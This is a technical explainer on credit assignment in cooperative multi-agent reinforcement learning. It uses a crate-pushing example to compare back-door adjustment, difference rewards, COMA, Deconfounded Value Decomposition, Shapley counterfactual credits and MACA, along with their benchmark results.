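Adjusting for A's action works only if the agents act at the same time. If A instead watched C and copied it nine times out of ten, C's acting would raise the team's reward by 8 on average, but a comparison that held A's action fixed would give zero, because C would affect the reward only through A's action. The signal must also affect the reward only through the agents' actions. If the prize were larger whenever the signal was on, adjusting for A's action would not be enough.

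### Actions that nobody tried

The adjustment formula uses the average reward for each of C's actions under each signal value. If both agents obeyed the signal perfectly, C would never rest while the signal was on, so we couldn't estimate the average reward for that case from the log. A and C would also have identical records, so we couldn't tell which agent had earned the reward. To avoid this, every action must have some chance of occurring in every situation, a condition that statisticians call positivity.

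Even if the condition holds, the informative rounds may be rare. A and C act differently in 18% of rounds when they follow the signal with probability 0.9, but in only about 2% when they follow it with probability 0.99. Since training usually makes policies less random, a well-trained team's recorded play may be poor evidence of who contributed. ACD-MARL has this problem by design, because it learns only from successful episodes.

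Large teams add a second difficulty. *Learning Partial Action Replacement in Offline MARL* (2026) points out that a dataset of fixed size covers an exponentially smaller share of the joint actions as the team grows, even if it covers each agent's own actions well. For example, ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million joint actions in every state.

It is easier to evaluate a change to one agent's action than changes to several agents' actions at once. Jin and Montana (2025), in *Partial Action Replacement*, studied teams that learn from a fixed log. Their simplest method evaluates a new action for one agent and takes the teammates' actions from the log. They prove that if the agents acted independently when the log was recorded, the mismatch with the data grows only linearly with the number of agents whose actions change.

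On logs of random play in a navigation task, this method scored 77.7, and a method that changes all the agents' actions together scored 62.2. On logs of expert play, this method scored lower, at 97.2 against the other's 112. Jin and Montana suggest that experts may coordinate so tightly that changing even one action gives a combination the log doesn't contain. They also think that the value of some skilled manoeuvres only appears when several agents change their actions at once.

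### What the agents saw has to be in the log

To adjust for a variable, we need a record of it. Bareinboim and colleagues state the requirement as "no unmeasured confounder". The record must include every variable that the agent's policy took as input, and anything else that influenced the agent's choice must be noise unrelated to the rest of the environment.

When an unrecorded factor may influence both an agent's action and the result, recorded play doesn't determine the action's effect. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any Markov decision process where such confounding is possible, another produces the same statistics under passive observation but responds differently to interventions. In one of their examples, the standard methods estimate an action's expected reward as 0 when it is actually 0.4.

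In a Dec-POMDP, if the agents' random choices are independent, an agent's complete history meets the requirement for its own action, because its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) uses nothing else. But logs of local observations often contain less than the complete history. Suppose the signal flashes one step before the agents act, and both remember it. A log that pairs each action with the observation from the same step won't include the signal, and the false difference of 6.4 returns.

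An agent that judges a teammate from its own observations has a similar problem, because it may not see what the teammate was reacting to. Some common causes appear in no agent's observations. Ghosh and colleagues focus mainly on shared intent, such as a plan that expert demonstrators have in mind. Teams of language models may also act on files missing from the log.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives some idea of how much a hidden condition can lower performance, using single agents. PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm, succeeded 60–87% of the time when the condition was hidden and 98–99% of the time when it was given the condition. Errors in assigning credit probably don't explain the whole gap, since an agent that is given the condition can also choose better actions.

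### Randomising actions and recording the full state

Randomisation works even if nobody knows what the confounder is. Bareinboim and colleagues recount that the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed it for farm trials because farmers tended to use pesticides on their best land, which made the pesticides look more effective than they were. In the signal game, we could choose C's action by coin flip in a tenth of the rounds. In those rounds the team earns 5 on average whether C acts or rests, so the false effect disappears even if the signal was never recorded.

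We have to mark in the log which rounds used the coin. If we pool them with the others, the naive difference falls only from 6.4 to 5.76. Many learning algorithms already take random actions to explore, so marking them should take little extra work.

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that standard models assume there is no confounding because they take the point of view of the learner, which sets its own actions. That assumption is reasonable for an agent's fresh experience, as long as the analysis includes everything the agent used to choose its actions, but it is much less safe for logs from someone else's agents.

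Ghosh and colleagues tested randomisation in three coordination tasks. They replaced a share σ of the experts' actions with random ones, trained models to predict the next state, and tested the models on adversarial play. Prediction error fell steadily as σ rose, by up to a factor of a hundred in a navigation task. They measured only this error and did not test whether better predictions improved credit assignment.

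Their theory also shows that, to keep the error constant, the number of runs has to grow in proportion to 1/σⁿ for n agents. With σ = 0.1, that is a factor of 1,000 for three agents and a million for six. The number grows this fast because the model has to cover every combination of actions. Randomising one agent at a time takes far fewer runs, if we only want to know what that agent's action changes among its present teammates.

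Another option is to train in a simulator that records the full state and every agent's action. In a Dec-POMDP, the expected reward at a given step depends only on these, so no hidden variable can distort an estimate of R(s, **a**). The return over a whole run is harder to estimate because teammates' later actions depend on what they remember, which the current state may not include. A model of the return therefore also needs their histories.

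### Teammates that change

A log made during training usually mixes many versions of each policy, which can create confounding even if the agents have no signal to follow. Suppose A and C each act with probability 0.1 in the first half of training and 0.9 in the second half. The stage of training now confounds the comparison exactly as the signal did. C looks useful only because its policy changed at the same time as A's, and the pooled log again gives an average of 8.2 when C acts and 1.8 when it rests.

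Comparing rounds within each stage removes the error, and the stage is easy to record. But policies drift gradually, so the stages have to be short, which leaves fewer rounds to compare in each.

Policies can also change after the log ends. In the crate game, an analyst may correctly estimate from an early log that A's average effect is 5, but the effect falls to 1.8 once B and C push nine times in ten.

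We can update the old estimate with the formula from Ghosh and colleagues. The environment determines the reward for each joint action, so we can estimate that reward from the old log and then average over the teammates' current policies. With B and C pushing nine times in ten, the old crate log gives the correct 1.8. We need to know the current policies, and the old log must contain every combination of actions that the new team uses.

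### Deconfounded Value Decomposition

Li, Kuang and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied back-door adjustment to value decomposition, the family of methods that includes QMIX. These methods build the team's value from values computed for the agents:

Q_tot = Σⱼ kⱼ Q̂ⱼ

The weights kⱼ, which Li and colleagues call credits, come from a network that reads the global state s. The confounder they posit is "the environment", E, which they define broadly enough to include the agents' neural networks. E influences both the state and the agents' trajectories τ, meaning their histories of observations and actions. The trajectories in turn influence Q_tot, so there is a back-door path s ← E → τ → Q_tot. The adjustment would be

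P(Q_tot | do(s)) = Σ_τ P(Q_tot | s, τ) · P(τ)

Li and colleagues consider it impractical to sample trajectories from P(τ), so their method, DVD, uses a substitute:

1. Each agent's recurrent network summarises its trajectory as a list of numbers, the hidden state.
2. A graph links every agent's hidden state to every other agent's.
3. Several attention layers, four or eight depending on the benchmark, each turn this graph into a different representation.
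4. DVD combines each representation with the global state to get a set of weights, and averages the sets.

DVD was added to three algorithms, QMIX, QPLEX and RODE, and each version was run ten times. With DVD, QMIX's win rate rose from about 10% to 50% on one very hard StarCraft II map, and by nearly 40 points to almost 100% on another. QMIX's score also doubled in a task where agents scan for moving targets.

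DVD made almost no difference to the results on a map called "corridor" or to the final results in a pursuit task. It made QMIX slightly worse on a map where QMIX already did well. Li and colleagues suggest that credit assignment matters little in "corridor", and that a more complicated model can worsen results when there is little confounding to remove.

The gains probably did not come from removing confounding. The adjustment formula averages over the trajectories that could have occurred, just as the signal example averages over rounds with the signal on and rounds with it off. But DVD's representations at a given step all come from the same trajectories that did occur. In the signal game, this would be like averaging eight descriptions of the signal being on, without including the rounds when it is off.

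Li and colleagues tested one, four and eight representations on one map. Performance improved with each increase, which they attribute to better adjustment. However, more attention layers also give the network more capacity, and the test doesn't separate the two effects. They acknowledge that the graph network accounts for part of the improvement. But two other graph-based methods did poorly on two of the three maps used to compare them, so adding a graph is not enough by itself.

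No experiment compared the learned weights with known contributions. Also, DVD's intervention is on the state, do(s), so even a perfect correction would not show what one agent's action changed.

### Adding a causal model to standard algorithms

Briglia and colleagues, whose agents use learned causal graphs to rule out poor actions, do intervene on actions. Their filter removes the actions whose estimated rewards score in the bottom quarter. If any score in the top quarter, it leaves only those. The mixed results break down by task and algorithm as follows:

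| Task | Independent Q-learning | Value decomposition | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: agents steer to their own goals | better | agents closer to their goals | no gain |
| Flocking: agents circle a target together | no gain or worse | better | better |
| Give-way: agents pass in a narrow corridor | worse | better | better |

The unmodified algorithms already came close to the best possible score, so there was little room for improvement. In flocking, QMIX had a better collision score with the filter, and value decomposition had a more consistent one. Briglia and colleagues consider this result particularly relevant and see a possible use for causal models in safety, since the filter is meant to rule out disastrous actions.

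The failures make sense given the conditions above. The agents act at random while they learn their graphs, so nothing confounds an agent's own action. But its teammates are also acting at random at that stage, and they have learned to act differently by the time the filter matters.

In one version of the crate game, each push lowers the team's reward by 1. If B and C push half the time, the team earns 5.5 on average when A pushes and 1.5 when A rests, so the filter would remove resting. Once B and C always push, resting is A's best action, but the filter has already removed it.

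Briglia and colleagues also blame random play for uninformative data, and admit that they trusted the learned graphs without checking them. A useful experiment would test whether relearning the graphs as the teammates improve helps independent Q-learning in the give-way task.

### Graphs from experts and graphs from data

Zeng and colleagues divide causal reinforcement learning into methods where an expert supplies the causal graph and methods that learn it. Briglia and colleagues learned their graph with the PC algorithm, which infers it from which variables are independent once others are known. PC assumes that there are no hidden confounders, and even when there are none, it generally finds only a set of graphs that fit the data equally well.

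In the signal game, a complete log fits two graphs equally well. In the true graph, the signal prompts both agents. In the second, C's action switches on the signal, which then prompts A. C's effect is 0 in the true graph and 6.4 in the second. We can rule out the second graph if we know, from an expert or a timestamp for example, that the signal came before the actions.

If the log leaves out the signal, an algorithm that assumes no hidden confounders has to put an arrow between A and C to account for their correlation, although neither agent saw the other. FCI, a related algorithm, allows for hidden confounders, but it also returns a set of graphs.

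An expert can also make mistakes, such as leaving out a common cause, and applying the adjustment formula won't reveal them. But an expert's graph shows its assumptions, so others can dispute a particular arrow.

How much the graph helps depends on the data. Ghosh and colleagues trained 1,240 models and found that those with better graphs made better predictions, but only because more random actions improved both the graphs and the predictions. When the level of randomness was fixed and the full state was visible, a model without a graph did just as well. The discovered graph helped when agents saw only part of the state or when the layout changed. Models given a deliberately corrupted graph did worse than models without one.

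For artificial agents, we can get part of the graph without an expert or a discovery algorithm, because whoever built the agents knows which inputs each policy reads. Adjusting for all the inputs to an action blocks every back-door path into it, as long as the agents' random choices are independent. But an agent's full history rarely occurs twice, so we can't compare rounds with identical histories the way we compared rounds with the same signal. We have to rely on a model that generalises from similar histories.

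## Replacing one agent's action and comparing the reward

We can learn from a log what an agent's action changes only by finding rounds in which the agent acted differently. With a simulator or a good model of the reward, we can replace the agent's action at a single moment and compare the team's reward with what it would have been. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer of NASA turned this comparison into a learning signal around 2000. COMA, the best-known later version, makes the comparison with a learned model.

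### Difference rewards

The difference reward for agent i is the team reward minus what the team would have received if the agent had taken a default action, cᵢ:

Dᵢ = R(s, **a**) − R(s, (**a**₋ᵢ, cᵢ))

Here **a**₋ᵢ stands for the teammates' actions, which stay the same. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), Wolpert and Tumer called a version of this comparison the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him.

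In the crate game, the natural default action is "rest". When A and B push and C rests, A and B each get 10, because the crate would not have moved if either had rested. C gets 0, whereas the shared reward gave it 10 for resting.

An agent that learns from its difference reward is still working for the team. Suppose it considers switching from action x to action y while its teammates' actions stay the same. The default term is the same in both cases, so it cancels:

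Dᵢ(y) − Dᵢ(x) = R(s, (**a**₋ᵢ, y)) − R(s, (**a**₋ᵢ, x))

If an agent raises its difference reward by switching actions, the team reward rises by the same amount. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari show in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* that we can subtract anything from the team reward and keep this alignment, as long as what we subtract doesn't depend on the agent's own action. The shared reward is just as well aligned, since it subtracts nothing, but a difference reward also removes much of the variation that comes from teammates.

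Using a difference reward instead of a shared reward can greatly improve a team's results. In one test, 20 agents each placed one item in a bin and tried to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents with a difference reward used 3.3 bins on average, and agents with the shared reward used 7.8. Both groups combined learning with the same random search.

Difference rewards don't divide up the team reward. In the run above they add up to 20, twice what the team earned. If all three agents push, each gets 0, because the other two would have moved the crate anyway. That is the correct answer to the question of what one agent's push changed, but it leaves 10 points of reward that nobody earned. (Shapley values, which average over different subsets of the team, always add up.)

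### Choosing the default action

The second term in the formula is a reward the team never received. To get it, we need either the reward function or a simulator we can reset to the same state, plus one extra evaluation per agent at every step. We also have to pick the default action, and the crate game makes this look easier than it is. For example, it isn't obvious what a car in traffic would do by default.

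With "push" as the default, the crate game gives quite different numbers:

| What happened | Default "rest": A, B, C | Default "push": A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A and B push, C rests | 10, 10, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Only A pushes | 0, 0, 0 | 0, −10, −10 |
| All three push | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Under the first default, agents receive credit for making a success possible, while under the second, they receive blame for failures they could have prevented. Both defaults give an agent the same incentive, since the gap between pushing and resting is 10 whenever its action decides the outcome and 0 otherwise. But someone using the scores to judge who contributed would reach different conclusions depending on the default.

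The default also affects how fast agents learn. Wolpert and Tumer tested this on a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which agents choose which nights of the week to go to a bar that is dull when empty and unpleasant when crowded. The value of a night with y visitors is y · exp(−y/c), which peaks at c visitors, and the team reward is the sum over seven nights. In Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, 60 agents learned with three different defaults:

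- Staying at home worked well, but slightly less so when agents had to attend on more nights.
- Attending every night worked poorly when agents went on only a few nights, and well when they went on six.
- Attending every night "a little", by the same fraction, worked well throughout.

The shared reward also did worse as the number of nights rose, and it declined much more steeply than the reward using the first default. None of the three defaults was an action that an agent could take. This is allowed because the alignment argument only requires the default to be independent of the agent's choice.

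The fractional default worked best, but it requires an agent to know the attendance on all seven nights, while a default of staying at home requires only the attendance on the agent's own night. Removing the agent isn't always the best default. When 100 agents each chose three of four music formats, Wolpert and colleagues got better results by comparing each agent's choice with a default of all four formats than with a default of none.

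### Averaging over the agent's own policy

The fractional default worked well because it approximates something Wolpert and Tumer derived as nearly the best quantity to subtract. This is the average reward over the agent's own possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, call the result the aristocrat utility, because it compares an agent's action with the average one:

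AUᵢ = R(s, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | hᵢ) · R(s, (**a**₋ᵢ, a′))

The sum runs over the agent's actions a′. We don't have to choose a default, but we still need the reward for every alternative action. If each crate agent pushes with probability 1/2, then when only A and B push, A gets 10 − (½ × 10 + ½ × 0) = 5. B also gets 5, and C gets 10 − 10 = 0. When A pushes alone, A gets 0 while B and C get −5 each. The aristocrat utility assigns both credit and blame, at half the size of the values from the two defaults above.

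Wolpert and Tumer hesitated to use the aristocrat utility because of what they call a self-consistency problem. Its formula contains the agent's action probabilities, which change once the agent starts to learn from this signal. The signal is then no longer the aristocrat utility for the agent's new policy. Wolpert and Tumer instead used a fixed average action, which replaces the average of several rewards with the reward for one average action.

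That shortcut is reasonable when the reward changes smoothly but can fail when it has a threshold. In the crate game, the average action is half a push. Half a push plus one full push isn't enough to move the crate, so the approximation gives A the full 10, exactly as the default "rest" would. (Later work adapts the aristocrat utility to language models that act in turn.)

### How COMA works

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, made the comparison practical for games that can't be reset. COMA is short for the paper's "counterfactual multi-agent" policy gradients. It uses a centralised critic, a network that estimates the team's expected return, Q(s, **a**), from the full state and everyone's actions. The critic exists only during training, so the finished agents still act on their own observations. Training repeats these steps:

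1. The agents play with their current policies, and the training program records the states, actions and team rewards.
2. The critic learns to predict the returns. Its targets mix rewards that actually arrived with its own predictions for later steps.
3. For each agent, the critic takes in the state and the teammates' actual actions, and outputs one value for each action the agent could have taken.
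4. COMA computes the agent's advantage, which has the form of the aristocrat utility with returns in place of rewards: Aᵢ(s, **a**) = Q(s, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | hᵢ) · Q(s, (**a**₋ᵢ, a′))
5. Each policy moves in the direction Aᵢ · ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), so actions with a positive advantage become more likely.

The third step reduces computation. COMA's critic takes the teammates' actions as inputs, so it needs only one output for each action the agent could take. With five agents and ten actions each, that is ten outputs, while a critic with a separate output for every joint action would need 100,000. A single forward pass gives every value in an agent's sum.

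The subtracted sum is a baseline, and it doesn't change the average direction of learning. To see why, hold the state and the teammates' actions fixed, which makes the baseline a constant, b. Its average contribution to agent i's update is

Σ πᵢ(a | hᵢ) · ∇ log πᵢ(a | hᵢ) · b = b · Σ ∇πᵢ(a | hᵢ) = b · ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity π · ∇ log π = ∇π. The second uses the fact that an agent's action probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. This also resolves the self-consistency problem, because the baseline's average contribution to the gradient stays at zero even though the baseline shifts as the policy changes.

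The crate game shows what the baseline does change. If A's probability of pushing is a logistic function of a single parameter, then at probability 1/2 each update to that parameter is half the learning signal when A pushes and minus half the signal when A rests. A positive update makes pushing more likely, which is the right direction here.

| Learning signal for A | Average update | Variance | Runs with an update in the wrong direction |
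|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 1.25 | 10.9 | 1 in 8 |
| Team reward minus 5 | 1.25 | 4.7 | 1 in 4 |
| Difference reward, default "rest" | 1.25 | 4.7 | none |
| COMA with an exact critic | 1.25 | 1.6 | none |

All four signals have the same average effect on what A learns. A shared baseline of 5 reduces the variance as much as the difference reward does, but it moves A in the wrong direction in a quarter of runs.

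Because the average is unchanged, COMA can't correct laziness that doesn't lower the team reward. If B and C always push, A's advantage is 0 whether it pushes or rests. The convergence proof from Foerster and colleagues also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Under its assumptions, the gradient shrinks to zero, but it is also zero when all three agents always rest, the worst outcome in the game.

*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* shows that COMA's baseline reduces the noise from teammates but leaves noise from the agent's own exploration. Suppose A pushes with probability 0.9 and exactly one teammate pushes, so the reward is 10 if A pushes and 0 if A rests. COMA's baseline is 9, so a push gets +1 and a rest gets −9. The resulting updates are 0.1 for a push and 8.1 for a rest, so most of the learning depends on the rare rounds in which A rests. With a baseline of 1, both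 updates would be 0.9, which is also the average of COMA's updates. The paper derives the baseline with the lowest variance and reports that it improves COMA in StarCraft. However, the baseline of 1 is odd as a measure of credit, since it makes a push worth 9 and a rest only −1.

### StarCraft, and what later benchmarks found

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in StarCraft, where one agent controls each unit. They made the task harder than earlier versions by letting units see only as far as they could shoot and by removing a built-in command that walks a unit into range before it attacks. With five marines, a hand-written strategy won 98% of battles when units had a full field of view, but only 66% in this harder version. All agents received the same reward, based on damage dealt and taken, with bonuses for kills and for winning.

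They ran 35 training trials per method. The table gives average win rates in per cent at the end of training:

| Units on each side | Hand-written strategy | Best independent learner | Critic predicts V(s) | Critic predicts Q, shared baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 67 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 36 | 39 | 47 |

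The last two columns give the most informative comparison because those methods differ only in the baseline. The counterfactual baseline added a moderate 4 to 10 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap on three of the four maps. Using a centralised critic made a larger difference on most maps. With mixed units, the hand-written strategy still beat COMA's average.

Later comparisons by other researchers were much less favourable to COMA. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) tested nine algorithms on 25 tasks and tuned each algorithm separately for each environment. COMA had one of the lowest scores in most tasks. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Complex Fully Cooperative Tasks* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared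 eleven algorithms and reached a similar conclusion, though it ran COMA with a software library's default settings.

Two especially relevant competitors are MAA2C and MAPPO. MAA2C's critic predicts V(s) from the state alone and gives all agents the same advantage, so it does not separate their contributions. MAPPO is similar but limits how far a policy can move in one update, which lets it reuse each batch of data several times. The scores below are average returns, and higher is better.

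| Task | Benchmark | COMA | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 4 agents, 15 × 15 grid, 3 food items | Papoudakis and colleagues | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots, smallest layout | Papoudakis and colleagues | 1.2 | 32.5 | 49.4 |
| StarCraft, map MMM2 | Papoudakis and colleagues | 7.0 | 10.4 | 17.8 |
| Cooking together in a cramped kitchen | Papadopoulos and colleagues | 0.2 | 287 | 280 |
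| Five agents covering five landmarks | Papadopoulos and colleagues | −2,003 | −2,313 | −1,910 |

MAA2C scored higher than COMA in all 19 tasks that Papoudakis and colleagues ran outside simple matrix games. This reverses the original 2017 result, in which COMA beat a V(s) method that is essentially MAA2C. In the other benchmark, the landmark task is an exception, with COMA staying close to the better algorithms. *SMIX(λ)* (2019), which presents a rival method, found that COMA learned quickly in StarCraft battles with identical units on both sides but was ineffective with mixed or unequal forces.

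Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls COMA very influential but no longer widely used, because newer methods tend to do better.

The benchmarks don't show that the counterfactual comparison itself is a bad idea, because COMA and MAA2C also differ in what their critics have to learn. Papoudakis and colleagues found very high variance in COMA's advantages, but in the crate game with an exact critic, COMA had less variance than a shared baseline. COMA's trouble in practice therefore probably comes from errors in the learned critic, perhaps made worse by the agents' own exploration.

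### What the critic has to get right

A simulator returns the true reward for an untried action, but a critic must estimate it from similar cases. COMA's advantage always depends on such estimates, because the agent took only one of its possible actions in the given state with the given teammates' actions.

A critic that takes the full state and all the agents' actions as input avoids hidden confounding of the immediate reward, but it still requires positivity, meaning that the alternative actions must have some chance of being taken in the same situation. Examples of these alternatives become rare as the agents' policies become less random.

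COMA sets a minimum probability for every action so that agents keep exploring. In the StarCraft experiments, this minimum fell over 750 episodes to 0.02 divided by the number of actions, which would be 0.01 with two actions. If all three crate agents drifted toward resting and pushed only 1% of the time, at least two would push together in about one round in 3,400. A critic that had never been trained on such a round might predict 0 for every joint action. Every advantage would then be 0, so training would not make the agents more likely to push. Something similar may explain why COMA learned almost nothing in the warehouse experiments, where robots earn a reward only after a long sequence of correct actions.

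Whether a critic's error biases learning depends on where the error enters the calculation. Suppose each crate agent pushes half the time, and the critic wrongly predicts a reward of 10 when B pushes alone. When A and B push, A's advantage is 10 − 10 = 0 instead of 5. When B pushes alone, A's advantage for resting is 0 instead of −5. A's average update falls from 1.25 to 0.625. More data won't fix this unless it also corrects the critic. If the critic made the same mistake about C pushing alone, A would learn nothing.

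The critic's error affects both terms of the advantage, but only the error in the first term, Q(s, **a**), can bias the gradient. An error in the baseline averages out to zero by the proof above, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the agent's own action. An error in Q(s, **a**) also averages out if it is the same for all of the agent's actions, but it shifts the average gradient if it differs between actions.

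Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) use this in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*. Their method, Dr.ReinforceR, uses the actual reward as the first term and a learned reward model only in the baseline. With the same mistake about B, A would get 0 for pushing alongside B and −10 for leaving B to push alone. A's average update remains 1.25, but the variance rises from 1.6 to 3.1. The mistake therefore slows learning without misdirecting it, at least in a one-step game.

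Castellini and colleagues also argue that a reward model is easier to learn than COMA's critic, because the reward for a joint action stays the same throughout training. The returns a critic predicts change whenever the policies do, and the critic learns partly from its own predictions. If it lags behind the policies, its estimates reflect teammates' earlier behavior, which can also bias the updates.

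COMA has another source of bias when agents remember past observations, because the agents choose actions from their histories while the critic receives the state. Amato illustrates this with a problem in which two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors. The state includes the tiger's location, so a critic given only the state assigns no value to listening. Agents trained with that critic would open a door at random. Giving the critic both the state and the histories removes this bias.

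### When teammates can respond

Holding the teammates' actions fixed can mislead when agents act in turn, as it can with recorded play. Suppose C always pushes the crate, and B waits to see what A does and pushes only if A rests. When A pushes, the team earns 10. If we replace A's push with a rest and hold B's action fixed, C pushes alone and the team earns nothing, so A's push appears to be worth 10. If we let B respond, B pushes and the team still earns 10, so A's push was worth nothing.

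COMA can handle this case if we model the two choices as separate steps. At A's step, an exact critic predicts a return of 10 for either action because its prediction includes what B will do next, so A's advantage is 0. The critic averages over the teammates' later responses under their current policies, so the advantage measures an average effect given the current situation, not how one particular run would have continued.

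A difference reward computed separately at each step leaves out all later responses to an agent's action. For example, in the first step of a two-step task, A can open a gate, but no reward arrives. In the second, B and C collect 10 if the gate is open, whatever A does then. Opening the gate is worth 10 to the team, but A never learns to do it because its difference reward is 0 in both steps. The first step has no reward to compare, and A's action in the second doesn't affect the reward.

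This is a problem for the convergence proof from Castellini and colleagues, whose method adds up difference rewards over a run. The proof treats the whole subtracted sum as independent of the agent's current action, but here 10 is subtracted in the second step only because A opened the gate. COMA instead compares predicted returns, which gives A an advantage of +5 for opening the gate if it does so half the time.

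Wolpert and Tumer instead reset everything the agent's action affects, including its teammates' later actions, to a fixed default value. In the gate example, this also resets B's and C's collecting, so the subtracted reward is 0 and A gets the full 10. We need to know what the action affects, but we don't have to simulate what would have happened without it.

The drawback is that the comparison is no longer with a situation that could have occurred. If B and C would have found another way in, resetting their actions gives A credit for 10 points that the team would have earned anyway. The signal still rewards A for actions that are good for the team, because the reset values don't depend on what A does.

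## Dividing credit when agents matter only in combination

When all three agents push in the crate game, difference rewards and COMA give each of them 0, because both methods replace one agent's action at a time and the other two pushes are still enough. Any one agent was therefore redundant, but the team would have done worse if all three had rested.

To measure what agents contribute together, we have to replace several actions at once. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members, does this for every subset of the team and averages the results.

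### The Shapley value

A coalition S is any subset of the team. Let v(S) be the reward the team would get if the members of S kept their real actions and everyone else took a default action. In a team of n agents, agent i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that don't include agent i. The second bracket is agent i's marginal contribution, the change in reward when i joins S. The first bracket is a weight. If all agents start with the default action and switch to their real actions one at a time in random order, the weight is the probability that the agents who switch before i are exactly the members of S.

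According to Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, this is the only way to divide the full payoff that satisfies three axioms:

- Symmetry: two agents that contribute equally to every coalition get equal credit.
- Dummy player: an agent gets no credit for teamwork if its presence adds nothing to what others achieve.
- Additivity: if the reward is the sum of two rewards, each agent's credit is the sum of its credits for the two.

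Dividing the full payoff is usually listed as an axiom, called efficiency. Here it means the credits add up to the actual reward minus what the team would have earned if every agent had taken the default action.

If the default action is "rest" and all three agents push, a coalition earns 10 if it has at least two members and 0 otherwise. The crate moves when the second agent switches from resting to pushing, whatever the order. Each agent is second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 10 × 2/6 = 10/3.

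If C rests, only the coalitions that contain both A and B earn 10. C never changes what a coalition earns, so it gets 0. A and B each come after the other in half of the orders, so they get 5 each. In both rounds the credits add up to 10.

### Estimating coalition values with a critic

Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used this calculation to train teams of StarCraft units. (They later developed Deconfounded Value Decomposition.) Replaying a battle with every possible subset of units would be impractical, so their method asks a centralised critic instead:

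1. The critic learns to predict the team's return from all the agents' observations and actions.
2. To value a coalition, the program gives the critic the real observations but replaces some of the agents' actions with a default, a vector of zeros.
3. Agent i's marginal contribution is the change in the critic's prediction when the program also replaces agent i's action.
4. The average over several coalitions is agent i's credit.
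5. Agent i's own network learns to predict this credit, and the agent mostly picks the action with the highest prediction.

The number of coalitions doubles with each additional agent. In a team of 8, each agent has 128 possible coalitions of teammates, and in a team of 25 it has almost 17 million. Li and colleagues therefore sample five coalitions per agent at each step, which takes about ten critic predictions per agent regardless of team size. They acknowledge that sampling "might slightly break" efficiency and symmetry, since identical agents can draw different coalitions.

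The credits also depend on how the program draws the coalitions, which the paper describes only as random. The formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, so the program should pick a size first, with each size equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. If it makes every coalition equally likely, each agent's average credit when all three push is 5 rather than 10/3, and the credits add up to 15 rather than 10.

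Li and colleagues tested the method on six StarCraft II maps. On the three easiest it won nearly every battle, as did QMIX. The harder maps gave mixed results, shown here as mean win rates in per cent:

| Units | QMIX | COMA | SQDDPG | QPD | Shapley Counterfactual Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 colossus, 3 stalkers, 5 zealots on each side | 90 | 15 | 2 | 72 | 60 |
| 3 stalkers, 5 zealots on each side | 67 | 3 | 1 | 80 | 90 |
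| The same team against 3 stalkers, 6 zealots | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 |

QPD is the most useful comparison because it has the same critic design but divides the critic's estimate differently. The Shapley method beat it on two of these maps and lost on the third. SQDDPG, an earlier Shapley method that assumes agents act one after another, did badly on all three maps, so using Shapley values is evidently not enough by itself to get good results.

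Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the colossus, a powerful unit that every agent should attack first, which reduces the need for cooperation. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. They also compared their method with a version that replaces only one agent's action. Shapley values improved the win rate on two maps but not on a third, and made results more consistent between runs. All three maps were easy, so we don't know how much Shapley values contributed on the maps where the method's lead was largest.

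### Comparing at several levels at once

*Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Xie, 2025) introduces MACA, a method that avoids the sum over coalitions by considering only three groups for each agent. The motivating example is a warehouse where one agent carries a fridge with two others while also carrying a backpack by itself, so part of its reward depends on all three agents and part on it alone.

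For a group G that includes agent i, the baseline is the critic's average prediction when the members of G draw new actions from their policies and the other agents keep their real actions. MACA computes it for three choices of G:

- Agent i alone, which gives COMA's baseline.
- The whole team, which gives the baseline of MAPPO, the same for every agent.
- Agent i and the teammates most closely related to it. The critic contains an attention network, which weighs how relevant each agent's observation is to every other's, and the group includes each teammate whose weight passes a threshold.

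MACA subtracts a weighted average of these baselines from the critic's prediction for the real actions. The weights depend on the state, and a search algorithm adjusts them based on how much the team's return improves after an update. Like COMA's baseline, each of these averages over agent i's own action, so none of them changes the average direction of learning.

Suppose each agent in the crate game pushes half the time, the critic is exact, the middle group has two agents, and the three weights are equal. When all three agents push, the baselines for A are 10, 7.5 and 5. They average 7.5, so A's advantage is 2.5, where COMA would give it 0. But if C rests while A and B push, C also gets 2.5, because its baselines are the same. MACA credits an agent for its group's success without dividing that success among the members.

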